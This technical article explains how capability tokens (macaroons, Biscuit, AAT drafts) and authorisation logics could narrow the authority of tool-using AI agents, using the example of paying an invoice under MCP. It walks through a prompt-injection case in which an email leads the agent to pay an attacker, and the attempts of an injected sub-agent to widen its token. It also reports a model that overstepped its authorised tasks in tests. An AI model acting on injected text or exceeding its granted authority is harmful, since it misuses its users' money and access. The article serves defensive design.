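# Fine-Grained Permissions for Tool-Using AI Agents: Capability Tokens and Logic-Based Authorisation

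## Why an agent's standing permissions are too broad

Access control determines what people and programs may do to which resources. Most access control methods assume that a program does what its author wrote, for the person who started it. AI agents fit this assumption badly because a language model chooses their actions, partly based on text it has just read, and carries them out through tools that can read mail, change files or send payments. To be useful for many tasks, an agent usually holds permissions broad enough for all of them, and it keeps those permissions during a task that needs almost none.

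Capability tokens and authorisation logics could both narrow that authority. A capability token is a signed message that permits only the actions it states. An authorisation logic is a rule language in which a program works out whether a requested action follows from what somebody has granted.

### One errand, step by step

A user tells an agent, "Pay Northwind's March invoice, up to $500, and email the receipt to my accountant." The invoice is in the user's mailbox and is for $480. The agent carries out the task through tool calls, which are requests to run a named operation with particular arguments. It reads the invoice, calls send_payment(payee, amount), and sends an email.

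Suppose the agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting agents to outside services. MCP's development kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a deployment rarely consists of just a user and an application, and the payment is an example of this.

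1. The user types the request into the application. The user has logged in and owns the bank account, so the authority here is the user's own.
2. The model reads the request and the invoice and writes out a call, send_payment("Northwind", 480). The model holds no credential. Its output is text, which the program around it (the MCP client) turns into a network request.
3. The client sends the request to a payment server and attaches an access token, a string it obtained when the user approved access in a browser, perhaps weeks ago. The authority is still the user's, but in the breadth that the user approved then.
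4. The payment server calls the bank. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it to pass on the client's token, so it presents a separate one, which the bank's own authorisation server issued. The bank therefore checks what it has allowed the payment server to do with this account.
5. The bank moves the money.

The receipt travels in the same way through a mail server, on a different token.

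The $500 limit is lost at step 3. The user wrote it and the model read it, but the payment server receives only a payee, an amount and a token, and the bank receives no more than that. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of the field by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), traces the difficulty to the fact that the actor that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different entities.

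*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that buys a flight with the user's card details in its prompt and an instruction to stay within budget. Keeping to the budget then depends on the model's reliability and resistance to attack, so the paper proposes that the booking service store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit. Newer models do not appear to make instructions safer. In September 2026, Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI had called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model tended in internal tests to go beyond the tasks it had authority for without checking back.

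### Principals, lists and capabilities

A principal is a person, organisation, program or key to which one can attribute authority or a statement. The user, the agent, the payment server and the bank are all principals in the errand. Authentication establishes which principal a request comes from, and authorisation determines whether that principal may perform the requested action. As Surapani and colleagues note, an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. If the model wrote 4,800 instead of 480, every authentication step above would still succeed.

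Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the authority its job requires. Its classic statement is in Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which also describes complete mediation, the rule that the system must check every access, not just the first. These checks happen at the enforcement point, the component that every tool call must pass through and that can stop it. The payment server or a gateway between client and server could serve as the enforcement point, but the model cannot, because it produces the calls that need checking.

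The oldest way to write permissions down is the access matrix, which Butler Lampson set out in *Protection* (1971). Each row belongs to a principal, each column to a resource, and each cell lists the operations that the principal may perform. For the errand it might look like this:

| | Bank account | Mailbox | Receipts folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | view, pay | read, send | read, write |
| Agent | view, pay | read, send | read, write |
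| Accountant | none | none | read |

Real systems seldom keep the whole matrix in one place, and instead split it by column or by row. A column, kept with the resource, is an access-control list. For example, a bank account has a list of who may view it and who may pay from it, and the bank looks up the requester on each request. A row, split into its entries and held by the principal, is a set of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits certain actions on it. When the holder presents a capability, the system checks that it is genuine and covers the requested action, without needing to look up who is asking.

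The two arrangements can record the same matrix, but a list makes it easy for the owner to see who has access to the account and to remove people. Capabilities let a holder pass on one narrow piece of authority without involving the owner, but the owner may then find it hard to tell who holds what authority or to revoke it.

That definition requires a capability to be unforgeable, so an identifier that only names a resource does not qualify. MCP servers often issue identifiers of this kind for stored state, such as a shopping cart number, which the client sends back with later calls. An attacker may guess or come across one, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of one as authentication.

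The agent's row in the matrix is a copy of the user's, as happens when a user connects an account and approves everything on the screen. The cells are also coarse. "Pay" doesn't specify a payee, an amount or an end date, so even a careful user who trimmed the agent's row could only let the agent pay anyone or no one.

### The confused deputy

Ambient authority is authority that applies to whatever a program does because of who the program is, without the request naming it. For example, a program that a user starts on an ordinary computer can typically open any file the user can, just by naming it. Tool servers on the user's own machine work the same way, and the Model Context Protocol recommends that client software warn that these servers run with the same privileges as the client.

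Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives an example of what can go wrong. Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, offered its customers a Fortran compiler, which was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept a file in SYSX of statistics on how customers used the language, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

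A customer once specified SYSX's BILL as the file for debugging output, despite having no right to write there. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system correctly determined that the compiler could write to the file, but it had no way to check on whose behalf the compiler was writing. The compiler had authority from both its customer and its owner, and the system applied all of it each time the compiler opened a file. Fixing this inside the compiler is possible but awkward, because the compiler would have to repeat the operating system's check to see whether the customer could write to the debugging file, but skip that check for the statistics file, which customers rightly could not access.

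Hardy's remedy was to have the customer pass the compiler a capability, which is a reference to the output file, instead of the file's name. The compiler uses that capability to write debugging output and a separate one of its own to write the statistics. Customers can pass capabilities only for files they may write to, so a customer without one for BILL cannot start the attack.

The payment agent can be misused in the same way as the compiler. While looking for the Northwind invoice, the agent opens an email from a stranger, who writes that Northwind has changed banks and that the balance of $4,800 should go to a new account today. The model treats this as part of the job and writes a call that pays the stranger. The client attaches the user's token, as it does to every request. The payment server accepts the call because the token is valid and covers payments, and the bank pays. Like the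 customer, who had no access to BILL, the stranger had no access to the account but used a deputy that did.

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that steers it towards actions its user did not request. Surapani and colleagues treat it more as a way to bypass authorisation than as a flaw in machine learning. In their account, the inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a source of untrusted text, and the agent uses the human user's authority when it acts on injected text.

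An agent is in one respect worse off than Hardy's compiler. The compiler had separate lines of code for debugging output and for statistics, so a programmer could give each its own reference. In the usual agent design, the model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one body of text, and the resulting call doesn't record which of them prompted it.

Capabilities still help by limiting how much money can be lost through manipulation, though they don't prevent the manipulation itself. If the payment server required a reference that permitted only one payment of at most $500 to Northwind's known account, the stranger's call would fail even if the model had been deceived. A forged Northwind invoice for $499 might get through, but the money would at least go to Northwind.

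The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation uses "confused deputy" for a narrower attack, on a proxy server that presents a single fixed identity to a third-party service on behalf of all its clients. Once a user has approved that identity, a cookie in the browser lets later requests skip the consent screen. An attacker registers a new client, gets the user to click a crafted link, collects the resulting authorisation code, and exchanges it for a token. The proxy can prevent this credential theft by asking for consent separately for each client, but that would not protect the Northwind errand, where the token never leaves the software that rightly holds it.

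### From "may transfer money" to "may transfer $480 to Northwind"

The token in step 3 normally comes from OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorise an application to act on their account at another service without giving it their password. An OAuth token carries scopes, which are short strings such as `payments:write`. The service defines what each scope means, and the user sees the scopes once, on the consent screen.

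Suppose the account has 40 saved payees and a limit of $10,000 per transfer. Counted in cents, there are a million possible amounts for each payee, so payments:write permits 40 million different calls. The user's sentence permits only the 50,000 that pay Northwind $500 or less, and the invoice reduces those to one. The scope also lets the agent repeat any of the 40 million calls tomorrow, although the user asked for one payment.

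The last reduction, from 50,000 calls to one, differs from the rest because it relies on a figure the user didn't supply. The user set the $500 ceiling, but the $480 comes from an invoice in a mailbox that anyone can send mail to. A permission for exactly $480 is tighter, but it is only as trustworthy as that invoice.

OAuth has had a way to express such permissions since 2023, when Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, defined Rich Authorization Requests. A client can send a parameter called authorization_details, which holds structured data where a scope holds a bare string. The IETF, the body that publishes the standard, illustrates it with a credit transfer that names the currency, the amount, the creditor and the creditor's account. Adapted to the errand, the core of the request would be:

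```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "480.00" },
  "creditorName": "Northwind"
}
```

A token issued on these terms, and enforced by a server that can interpret them, would permit the payment the user wanted and refuse the stranger's. But this form states an exact amount, so to allow "up to $500" the bank would have to define a type of request with a field for a maximum. The client also can't fill in $480 until the agent has read the invoice, so the request for approval arrives in the middle of the task. And if the stranger's email has already misled the agent, the agent will submit the stranger's details. The consent screen will then show the wrong payee, and the protection will depend on whether the user reads it.

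### What the Model Context Protocol checks

The current revision of MCP dates from 28 July 2026 and replaced the one from 25 November 2025. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next revision.

Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol, whose *Authorization* (2026) covers servers that a client reaches over HTTP. A local server that communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment, which in practice often means ambient authority. Over HTTP, a client without a token gets an error pointing it to an authorisation server. The client opens a browser, the user approves, and the client receives a token to attach to every later request.

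On each request, the server must check that the token is valid and unexpired, and that the authorisation server issued it only for this server. If the token lacks a scope that the operation needs, the server should refuse the request and list the missing scopes. These checks prevent a token stolen from a calendar service from working at the payment server. However, they don't compare the payee or the amount with what the user asked for, so the stranger's $4,800 payment passes all of them.

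The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server work out the required scopes from the arguments of a particular request. A payment server could require one scope for transfers under $500 and another for larger ones, and the stranger's call would then send the user back to the browser for a fresh approval. Each server's developer decides whether to do this. The protocol defines no common vocabulary for amounts or payees, and it does not build on RFC 9396, which would supply a structure for one. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), an individual's draft and not yet an agreed standard, would let a server reject a call for inadequate authorisation details and send back the details the client should request, much as MCP servers now do with scopes.

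Permissions under these rules tend to grow over time. When a server refuses a call because the token lacks a scope, the client should request a new token with the missing scope and all those it requested before, so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other operations. This works against least privilege. Suppose the agent starts with a scope for viewing the balance and adds payments:write to pay Northwind. When the user asks only for the balance the next week, the agent fetches it with a token that can also send money. The Model Context Protocol advises authorisation servers to issue short-lived tokens as a precaution against leaks, but these tokens expire after a set time, not when the task ends. A client with a refresh token can also renew the same authority without asking the user again.

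The July revision made several changes to authorisation but left this as it was. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a check that an authorisation response comes from the expected issuer, a rule that clients must not reuse credentials with a different authorisation server, and the retirement of an older way of registering clients. All three concern which parties are communicating.

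MCP maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) write in *The New MCP Roadmap* that the protocol's authorisation relies on a person approving access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud, act for an absent user, or hand narrower authority to sub-agents. Their plans include proof-of-possession tokens, which a thief cannot use without the matching key, and a standard way to handle agent identity and delegation, in which one principal passes some of its authority to another. Proof of possession would not have stopped the payment to the stranger, because the agent's own client sent the request with its own token. Narrower delegation could, if it limits payees and amounts.

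## How capability tokens carry and narrow authority

A service usually issues a credential without information about what the task will need. A payment server cannot predict that a user will want to pay Northwind up to $500, and the user's application cannot predict that the agent will hand the payment to a second agent after reading the invoice. Capability tokens suit this situation because any holder can narrow a token's authority before passing it on, without contacting the issuer. The enforcement point can then check that no holder widened it.

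### From kernel tables to messages

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described capabilities in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), and Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) traces the idea to that paper. In their design, the supervisor (the kernel, in today's terms) keeps a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it. The program never handles an entry itself and refers to it only by number. For example, it can ask to write to the object that entry 3 points to.

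Because the kernel keeps the list, a program cannot forge a capability. Copying the number 3 into another program does not transfer the capability, since 3 refers to a different entry there, or to none. To share an object, a program must have the kernel add an entry to the other program's list, so the kernel always has a record of which programs hold which capabilities.

A capability sent between machines is a string of bits, and no kernel protects it from the programs that read it. Cryptography can make the string unforgeable. In the simplest scheme, the service issues a long random number, records the number and its rights in a table, and refuses any request that doesn't include a number from the table. But any program that sees the number can copy it, and the copy works as well as the original. Credentials with this property are called bearer tokens, and they include most web cookies,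 API keys and OAuth tokens.

Another drawback of a random number is that its holder cannot narrow the authority it grants. If the user's application holds a number that permits all payments but should give the agent less authority, it must either relay each of the agent's requests itself or request another number from the payment server.

### Building a macaroon for Northwind

In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) proposed a bearer token whose authority any holder can narrow on their own. It generalises earlier work that goes back to Amoeba, a distributed operating system. The construction uses HMAC, a function that computes a short value from a secret key and a message. Anyone with the key can recompute the value, but nobody else can produce the right value for a new message or work out the key from a value.

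The payment server starts with a root secret K and an identifier, id, that tells it which secret to use. It computes sig_0 = HMAC(K, id). Each caveat, or condition on the token's use, then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

sig_i = HMAC(sig_(i-1), caveat_i)

Suppose the server issues a macaroon for the user's account with one caveat, which restricts it to payments. Before giving it to the agent, the user's application adds four more:

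```
sig_0 = HMAC(K, id)
sig_1 = HMAC(sig_0, "operation = send_payment")
sig_2 = HMAC(sig_1, "payee = Northwind")
sig_3 = HMAC(sig_2, "amount <= 500 USD")
sig_4 = HMAC(sig_3, "time < 2026-04-02 18:00 UTC")
sig_5 = HMAC(sig_4, "use once, r81")
```

The agent receives the identifier, the five caveats in plain text, and sig_5. It does not receive sig_0 to sig_4.

When the agent requests a payment, the server looks up K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with sig_5. It then tests every caveat against the request. For the stranger's $4,800 payment, the signature would match, but the payee and amount caveats would fail.

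To remove the last caveat, the agent would need sig_4. It has sig_5 and the caveat's text, but sig_4 was the key used to compute sig_5, and HMAC's output does not reveal the key. To remove the amount caveat from the middle, the agent would need sig_2, which it cannot recover either, to rebuild the chain. If the agent changes "500" to "5000" in the plain text, the signature the server recomputes will not match sig_5.

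The agent needs only sig_5, which it has, to add a caveat. It could compute HMAC(sig_5, "amount <= 10000 USD") and send the result, but the $500 limit would still apply because the server requires every caveat to hold. In Birgisson and colleagues' verification procedure, a caveat passes only if the server has found it true, so the server refuses a request if the token contains a caveat it does not understand.

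This protection works only against a program that never had the wider macaroon. The application still holds sig_1 and can use it to pay anyone. If it leaves sig_1 in a file that the agent can read, the agent can bypass the four extra caveats.

A change to the service can also give an existing macaroon more power. Birgisson and colleagues describe a storage service that at first offers only reading and later adds deletion. Old macaroons contain no caveat about operations, because reading was the only one, so they would now permit deletion too. The service can avoid this by allowing deletion only when a macaroon expressly permits it, or by putting a version number in the caveats.

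### Why the verifier needs the root secret

The server checks a macaroon by recomputing it from K, so anyone who can check a macaroon can also forge one with no caveats. The IETF Internet-Draft *Agent Delegation Chain* (September 2026) gives this as a reason to consider alternatives to macaroons for agents.

This matters little for the Northwind payment, because the payment server both issues and checks the macaroon. But a gateway run by another company might check tool calls for 20 services. With macaroons, it would need 20 root secrets, and an attacker who broke into it could create unlimited credentials for all of the services. Alternatively, the gateway could send each macaroon back to its issuer for checking, but then every tool call would depend on another network request.

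In return, macaroons take little computation. On a 2.33 GHz server of the time, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC, 458 for an RSA signature and 54,000 to generate an RSA key pair. RSA is a public-key method, in which a private key signs and a separate public key checks the signature. The gap in key generation mattered most to them because a public-key version of a macaroon needs a new key pair each time somebody narrows it.

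### Why single use needs a record

A server can check the payee, amount and expiry caveats using only the request and a clock. To enforce "use once", it also needs a record of the first payment, because the macaroon is identical the second time the agent sends it. Without that record, the server would accept the second payment.

The server therefore has to record that r81 has been used. If the server runs on several machines, they must share the record, or two requests that arrive at different machines at the same time could both succeed. The server can delete the record once the expiry time passes, since the macaroon no longer works after that.

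The server records a random value inside the caveat because the agent can't change it and other macaroons don't contain it. If the server recorded sig_5 instead, the agent could add a harmless caveat, obtain a new signature, and pay again. Recording id would prevent that, but the Northwind payment would then also use up any other macaroon that the application had derived from the same original.

### Conditions that another service checks

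A caveat can also require evidence from somebody other than the payment server. Suppose the user wants to confirm the payee on their phone through a separate approval service. Birgisson and colleagues call this a third-party caveat, and consider it their main innovation. It works as follows:

1. The application picks a random key, k, and sends it to the approval service with the condition "the user has confirmed Northwind as payee". The service returns both in an encrypted package that only it can open.
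2. The application encrypts a second copy of k, using the macaroon's current signature as the encryption key. It adds the package and this second copy to the macaroon as one caveat, and computes the next signature over both.
3. The agent sends the package to the approval service, which asks the user. If the user agrees, the service issues a second macaroon, called a discharge, with k as its root secret. It can add caveats of its own, such as an expiry two minutes away.
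4. The agent ties the discharge to the payment macaroon by hashing their signatures together, and sends both to the payment server.
5. The payment server recomputes the payment macaroon's chain. This gives it the signature it needs to decrypt k, with which it checks the discharge.

If a dishonest service tricks the agent into sending it the discharge, the hashing in step 4 prevents that service from using the discharge to satisfy the same caveat elsewhere.

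The payment server needs no account with the approval service and does not have to know who the user is there. The same mechanism can require a fraud check, or fresh confirmation every few seconds that the user is still logged in. But it adds network requests, and the approval is only as reliable as the information shown to the user. If the phone showed "Northwind" next to the stranger's account number, many users would probably tap yes.

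### Biscuit

Biscuit, a token format from the Eclipse Foundation, keeps the idea that any holder can add conditions but replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. A token is a chain of blocks. The issuer signs the first, called the authority block, with its root private key. That block's signature also covers a new public key, and the token carries the matching private key at its end. Leaving out some technical fields, a token with one added block looks like this:

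```
S_0 = Sign(root private key, block_0 + public key_1)
S_1 = Sign(private key_1,    block_1 + public key_2)
token = block_0, public key_1, S_0,
        block_1, public key_2, S_1, private key_2
```

To narrow the token, a holder generates another key pair, signs a new block with private key_2, and replaces private key_2 in the token with the new private key. The next holder can't remove the block, because a token ending at block_1 would have to contain private key_2, which this token no longer does. A holder can also seal the token by replacing the last private key with a signature made from it, after which nobody can add another block.

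Any service with the root public key can check all of this, but it cannot use that key to forge a token. The 20-service gateway would hold 20 public keys, which it could safely publish. Birgisson and colleagues had sketched a similar chain, but generating keys was slow. Biscuit's usual signature scheme, Ed25519, generates keys in a small fraction of the time they measured for RSA.

The blocks contain statements in Datalog, a rule language whose queries always terminate on a finite set of facts. The payment server could put one fact in the authority block, and the user's application could add two checks:

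```
// authority block, from the payment server
right("account-417", "pay");

// block 1, from the user's application
check if payee("Northwind"), amount($a), $a <= 500;
check if time($t), $t < 2026-04-02T18:00:00Z;
```

When a request arrives, the server adds facts about it, such as `payee("Northwind")` and `amount(480)`. It allows the payment if the right to pay is present, as its own policy requires, and every check in every block succeeds.

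Letting holders add facts as well as checks would be dangerous without a further rule. For example, the agent could request $4,800 for the stranger and append a block containing `payee("Northwind")` and `amount(480)`. If the server put all facts in one pool, the application's check would succeed because the pool would contain a payee called Northwind and an amount under 500, and the server would pay the stranger.

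Biscuit prevents this by limiting which facts each check can use. The check in block 1 can use facts from the authority block, from block 1 itself, and from the server. It can't use facts from block 2, so the agent's false statements can satisfy only the agent's own checks. By default, the server's policy uses only the server's facts and those in the authority block, so an agent can't grant any rights by appending `right("account-900", "pay")`.

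As a deliberate exception, whoever writes a check or policy can name an outside public key and accept facts from blocks signed with the matching private key. An approval service could supply `confirmed("Northwind")` this way, much as it would discharge a third-party caveat. This can't unexpectedly widen the grant, because someone whose statements are already trusted has to name the key first.

Biscuit does nothing special about theft, however. Like a macaroon, it normally works for whoever presents it.

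### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token format for agents that hand work to other agents. An agent can already get a narrower token through OAuth's token exchange, but this requires a request to the authorisation server at every handover. The draft removes that request and adds proof of possession.

The IETF's document tracker lists Niyikiza's draft as an individual submission outside any publication stream, so it is a proposal, not a standard. The latest revision, 01, is dated 15 June 2026 and expires on 17 December. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, which provides the reference implementation. The IETF draft on agent delegation chains takes a similar approach, with the stated intention of converging with Niyikiza's draft, so the details may well change.

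Niyikiza's revision 00, from March, had separate token types for delegating and for calling tools, and its examples limited file access with text patterns such as `/data/*`. Revision 01 has a single token type, and its core list of constraints contains no patterns. Anyone who wants to match file paths must register a constraint type with an exact procedure for comparing two constraints of that type. Comparing the raw text would be unsafe because a path such as `/data/../secrets` starts with `/data/` but points outside that directory.

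An Attenuating Authorization Token (AAT) is a signed JSON Web Token, a common format for credentials on the web. One of its fields uses the authorization_details structure from RFC 9396 to list tools and, for each tool, constraints on the arguments. After the user approves the Northwind errand, the authorisation server could issue a root token to the user's agent containing:

```json
"send_payment": {
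  "payee":  { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "Northwind" },
  "amount": { "constraint_type": "range", "min": 0, "max": 500 }
}
```

This form can express "up to $500" directly. The lower bound is worth including because a range with only a maximum would also accept negative amounts.

Once a tool has any constraint, the enforcement point must refuse a call that omits a listed argument or includes an unlisted one. If send_payment also accepted an optional account number, the enforcement point would refuse a call to pay "Northwind" at a new account given in the stranger's email, because the token does not list that argument. But the draft relies on the tool to match the name "Northwind" to the right bank account. If another tool lets the agent edit saved payees, the stranger could try to get the agent to change Northwind's saved account, and the payment token would not prevent this.

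The token also contains its holder's public key. For each tool call, the holder uses the matching private key to sign a short proof covering the token's identifier, the tool, the exact arguments, the time and a fresh random value. Somebody who copies the token but not the private key can't produce this proof. The private key has to stay in the program around the model, because anything in the model's context could leak, for example in an email.

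### Handing the payment to a sub-agent

Say the agent reads the invoice and passes the payment to a sub-agent that specialises in payments. It writes a child token with the same payee and this amount:

```json
"amount": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": 480 }
```

The agent creates the child token without involving the authorisation server. It includes the sub-agent's public key and a hash of the root token, and signs the child token with its own private key.

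The sub-agent then calls send_payment("Northwind", 480), sending both tokens and its proof. The payment server checks the root token against the authorisation server's public key, and checks the child against the key that the root token names. It also checks that:

- The child's depth is exactly one more than the root's and within the maximum the root sets. The issuer can use this maximum to limit how many times agents may pass the authority on.
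- The child expires no later than the root.
- The hash in the child matches the root. Otherwise, if the agent held a second root token for Northwind's April invoice, somebody could present the child as part of that task.
- The child permits no more than the root.

The last condition is the central one. The draft requires C(child) ⊆ C(parent), where C(token) is the set of calls that a token permits. The server can't list every possible call, so it compares the constraints by fixed rules. The child may not add a tool. Where the parent constrains a tool's arguments, the child must constrain exactly the same arguments, at least as tightly. An exact value may replace a range that contains it. Here, 480 lies between 0 and 500, so the child passes. The server then checks the call itself against the child token, verifies the proof, and pays.

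Now suppose that an injected instruction leads the sub-agent to try for $600. It has several ways to go about this, and the server refuses each one:

1. It calls the tool with 600 and its existing token. The token requires exactly 480.
2. It changes 480 to 600 in its token. The agent's signature no longer matches.
3. It derives a further token from its own, with an exact amount of 600. Under an exact constraint, the child's value must be identical to the parent's. A range up to 600 fails too, because no rule lets a range replace an exact value. If the agent had set a ceiling of 480, the server would reject a child with a ceiling of 600 because a child's maximum may not exceed its parent's.
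4. It presents the root token by itself. It lacks the agent's private key, and the root token stops at $500 anyway.

A macaroon needs no such comparison, because the server applies every caveat that anyone has added. An AAT verifier tests the call only against the last token in the chain, so a verifier that skipped the comparison would accept the $600 token. The draft uses a small set of constraint types because verifiers have to compare them. The rules also reject some child tokens that grant no extra authority. For instance, a child whose set of allowed payees contains only "Northwind" fails under a parent that requires exactly "Northwind", though the two permit the same calls.

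Niyikiza describes these comparison rules as the novel part of the design, and verification is still in progress. Automated checking found no counterexample with up to 8 constraints and 8 values, but it could have missed mistakes that appear only in larger cases.

Even perfect rules would not stop the sub-agent from paying Northwind more than once, because none of the constraint types limits how many times the holder may call a tool. For payments, the draft requires the server to remember each proof's random value, which stops a thief from replaying a captured proof. But until the token expires, the sub-agent can still sign a new proof and pay another $480. The payment server would have to prevent this itself, perhaps by refusing to pay the same invoice twice.

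The comparison also shows only that a child token is narrower than its parent, so it doesn't stop a deceived agent from choosing the wrong restriction. If the root token had allowed any payee, the stranger's email could have led the agent to derive a valid token naming the stranger as payee. The root token therefore has to name Northwind before the agent opens the mailbox.

### What a thief can do with each format

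Neil Madden raised a different problem when the draft appeared. Adding a caveat to a macaroon removes the earlier signature, so the recipient never receives a working copy of the wider token. An AAT chain includes all the parent tokens in full, and they remain valid, so Madden asked what would stop a sub-agent from using one. Niki Niyikiza (2026) replied on the OAuth mailing list that each token works only with its holder's private key, and that parents stay valid on purpose, so that an agent can delegate to several sub-agents and keep working. Niyikiza thus conceded that AATs, unlike macaroons, do not withhold the wider token from the recipient.

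The answer is sound as long as agents have separate keys. If an agent and its sub-agent run in the same program and share a key, the sub-agent can use the root token, which raises its limit from $480 to $500.

Macaroons can resist theft too. Madden (2018), in *Non-bearer macaroons*, suggests adding a final caveat to each request that contains a hash of the request and a timestamp or one-time value. Anyone who intercepts that macaroon can use it only to repeat the same request, and the server can refuse repeats. The holder never sends the reusable macaroon, but a thief who breaks into the holder's machine can still take it, as they could an AAT holder's private key.

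| | Macaroon | Biscuit | AAT draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed to verify | Root secret, which can also mint tokens | Issuer's public key | Issuer's public key |
| Offline checking | Only where the root secret is | Any service with the public key | Any service with the public key, but stopping replays needs shared records |
| Effect of a copied token | The thief can use it within its caveats | The thief can use it within its checks | Useless without the holder's private key |
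| Constraint language | Any conditions the service can interpret | Datalog | Fixed constraint types, plus registered extensions |

For one payment server that issues and checks its own credentials, macaroons look like the simplest choice. The public-key formats are worth their extra size when tokens pass between organisations. One AAT typically takes 1 to 4 kilobytes, and a chain often exceeds the header limits of common web servers, so Niyikiza recommends sending the chain in the request body. The draft does not define how to send it there, and a Model Context Protocol client and server would need a separate agreement before they could use AATs.

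### The old objections: confinement and revocation

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects two objections that had been made to capabilities for decades: that they cannot be confined, because a holder can always pass them on, and that they cannot be revoked, because the copies are out of reach. It also rejects the claim that capabilities and access-control lists are equivalent. Its arguments concern capabilities protected by an operating system or programming language, and only some of them hold for tokens.

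Earl Boebert gave a well-known form of the confinement objection in 1984. A program with low clearance stores a capability to write to a public file. A program with high clearance, which may read low-clearance data but must not write to it, reads the capability and can now copy secrets into the public file. Miller and colleagues reply that this treats capabilities as ordinary data that anyone can copy. In the systems they defend, reading data never yields a capability. A program can pass a capability only to a program that it already has a capability to reach, so a program that starts with no outside connections can't leak anything.

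This reply does not apply to a copyable token, because a token is ordinary data and an agent that can send email can also send the token. Proof of possession makes the copy useless, but the agent could still sign requests on an outsider's behalf. A depth limit doesn't prevent that either, since the agent would be making the calls itself.

The reply holds again if the model never sees the token. The program around the model already attaches the credential, so it can keep the tokens in a numbered list and let the model refer to "payment permission 3". Dennis and Van Horn's kernel let programs refer to their capabilities by number in the same way. An injected instruction could then make the model misuse permission 3, but could not make it reveal the token.

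Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities can be revoked, using a pattern that David Redell described in 1974. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob access to a file and be able to withdraw it later. She creates a forwarding object, which passes Bob's requests to the file, and gives Bob a capability to the forwarder. When she switches the forwarder off, Bob and anyone he shared the capability with still have it, but it no longer gives them access to the file. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro explain that earlier proofs had found revocation impossible because they covered only which programs hold access to which objects, and left out what an object such as the forwarder does with a request.

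This reply also applies to tokens, because copying a token doesn't copy what it depends on. If the payment server stores a separate root secret for each macaroon it issues, deleting the secret disables that macaroon and every macaroon derived from it. A third-party caveat can have the same effect by requiring fresh discharges from a service that the user can tell to stop issuing them. A gateway that holds the real token and relays the agent's calls is literally a forwarder.

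All of these revocation methods give up some of the independence that makes tokens attractive, since someone must check a current record before each payment. A verifier that uses only the tokens and a public key can't detect that the user withdrew permission a minute ago. The AAT draft leaves revocation out for this reason and relies on short lifetimes, with the last token in a chain lasting about as long as one tool call.

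Access control lists and capabilities can record the same access matrix, but only a capability combines a resource's name with the authority to use it. That combination would have prevented the confused deputy problem in Hardy's compiler. A token offers this protection only as far as it names the resource. An ordinary `payments:write` token names no payee, so the agent can still be tricked into paying any payee on the account. The macaroon for Northwind allows the agent to pay only Northwind.

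## How authorisation logics decide a request

A capability token carries a list of conditions, and the payment server tests each one against the request. A list is not enough when the server must combine statements from several parties, because it then needs rules about whose statements to accept on which subject. Suppose the server should pay at an agent's request only if the account's owner has appointed the agent, the owner's billing service has recorded an invoice for the amount requested, and that amount is within the owner's limit. The server would need rules for accepting the owner's statements about the appointment and the limit, and the billing service's statements about the invoice.

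An authorisation logic can express both the statements and the rules. *Delegation Logic* (Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum, 2003) treats each request as a "proof-of-compliance" problem, in which the credentials must prove that the request complies with the policy. If the payment server can derive the permission, it makes the payment; otherwise, it refuses.

### "Says" and "speaks for"

The basic notation comes from *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993). The formula "A says s" attributes the statement s to the principal A. The statement can be a claim, such as "invoice 31 is for $480", or a request, such as "pay Northwind $480".

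Cryptographic keys count as principals because a person cannot communicate with a program directly. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) point out in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* that every statement reaches a computer over some channel, such as a keyboard or a signing key. The payment server therefore receives "key K says pay Northwind $480" and has to work out whose request that is. It does this using the relation "A speaks for B", under which B says s whenever A says s. If K speaks for the user, the server can treat the request as the user's.

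Neither relation makes a statement true. If "A says s" implied s, anyone could gain a permission by asserting it. The stranger could send the message "the agent may pay me $4,800", and the agent would then be permitted to make the payment.

Abadi and colleagues leave that implication out of the logic, so that each service adds it only where it wants it. They write "A controls s" for "if A says s, then s", and an access-control list becomes a set of such premises. When the user asks for the payment directly, the bank can reason as follows:

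1. K speaks for the user. (The bank has a record of the user's key.)
2. K says pay Northwind $480. (This is the signed request.)
3. The user says pay Northwind $480. (This follows from 1 and 2.)
4. The user controls "pay Northwind $480". (The account's access-control list contains this.)
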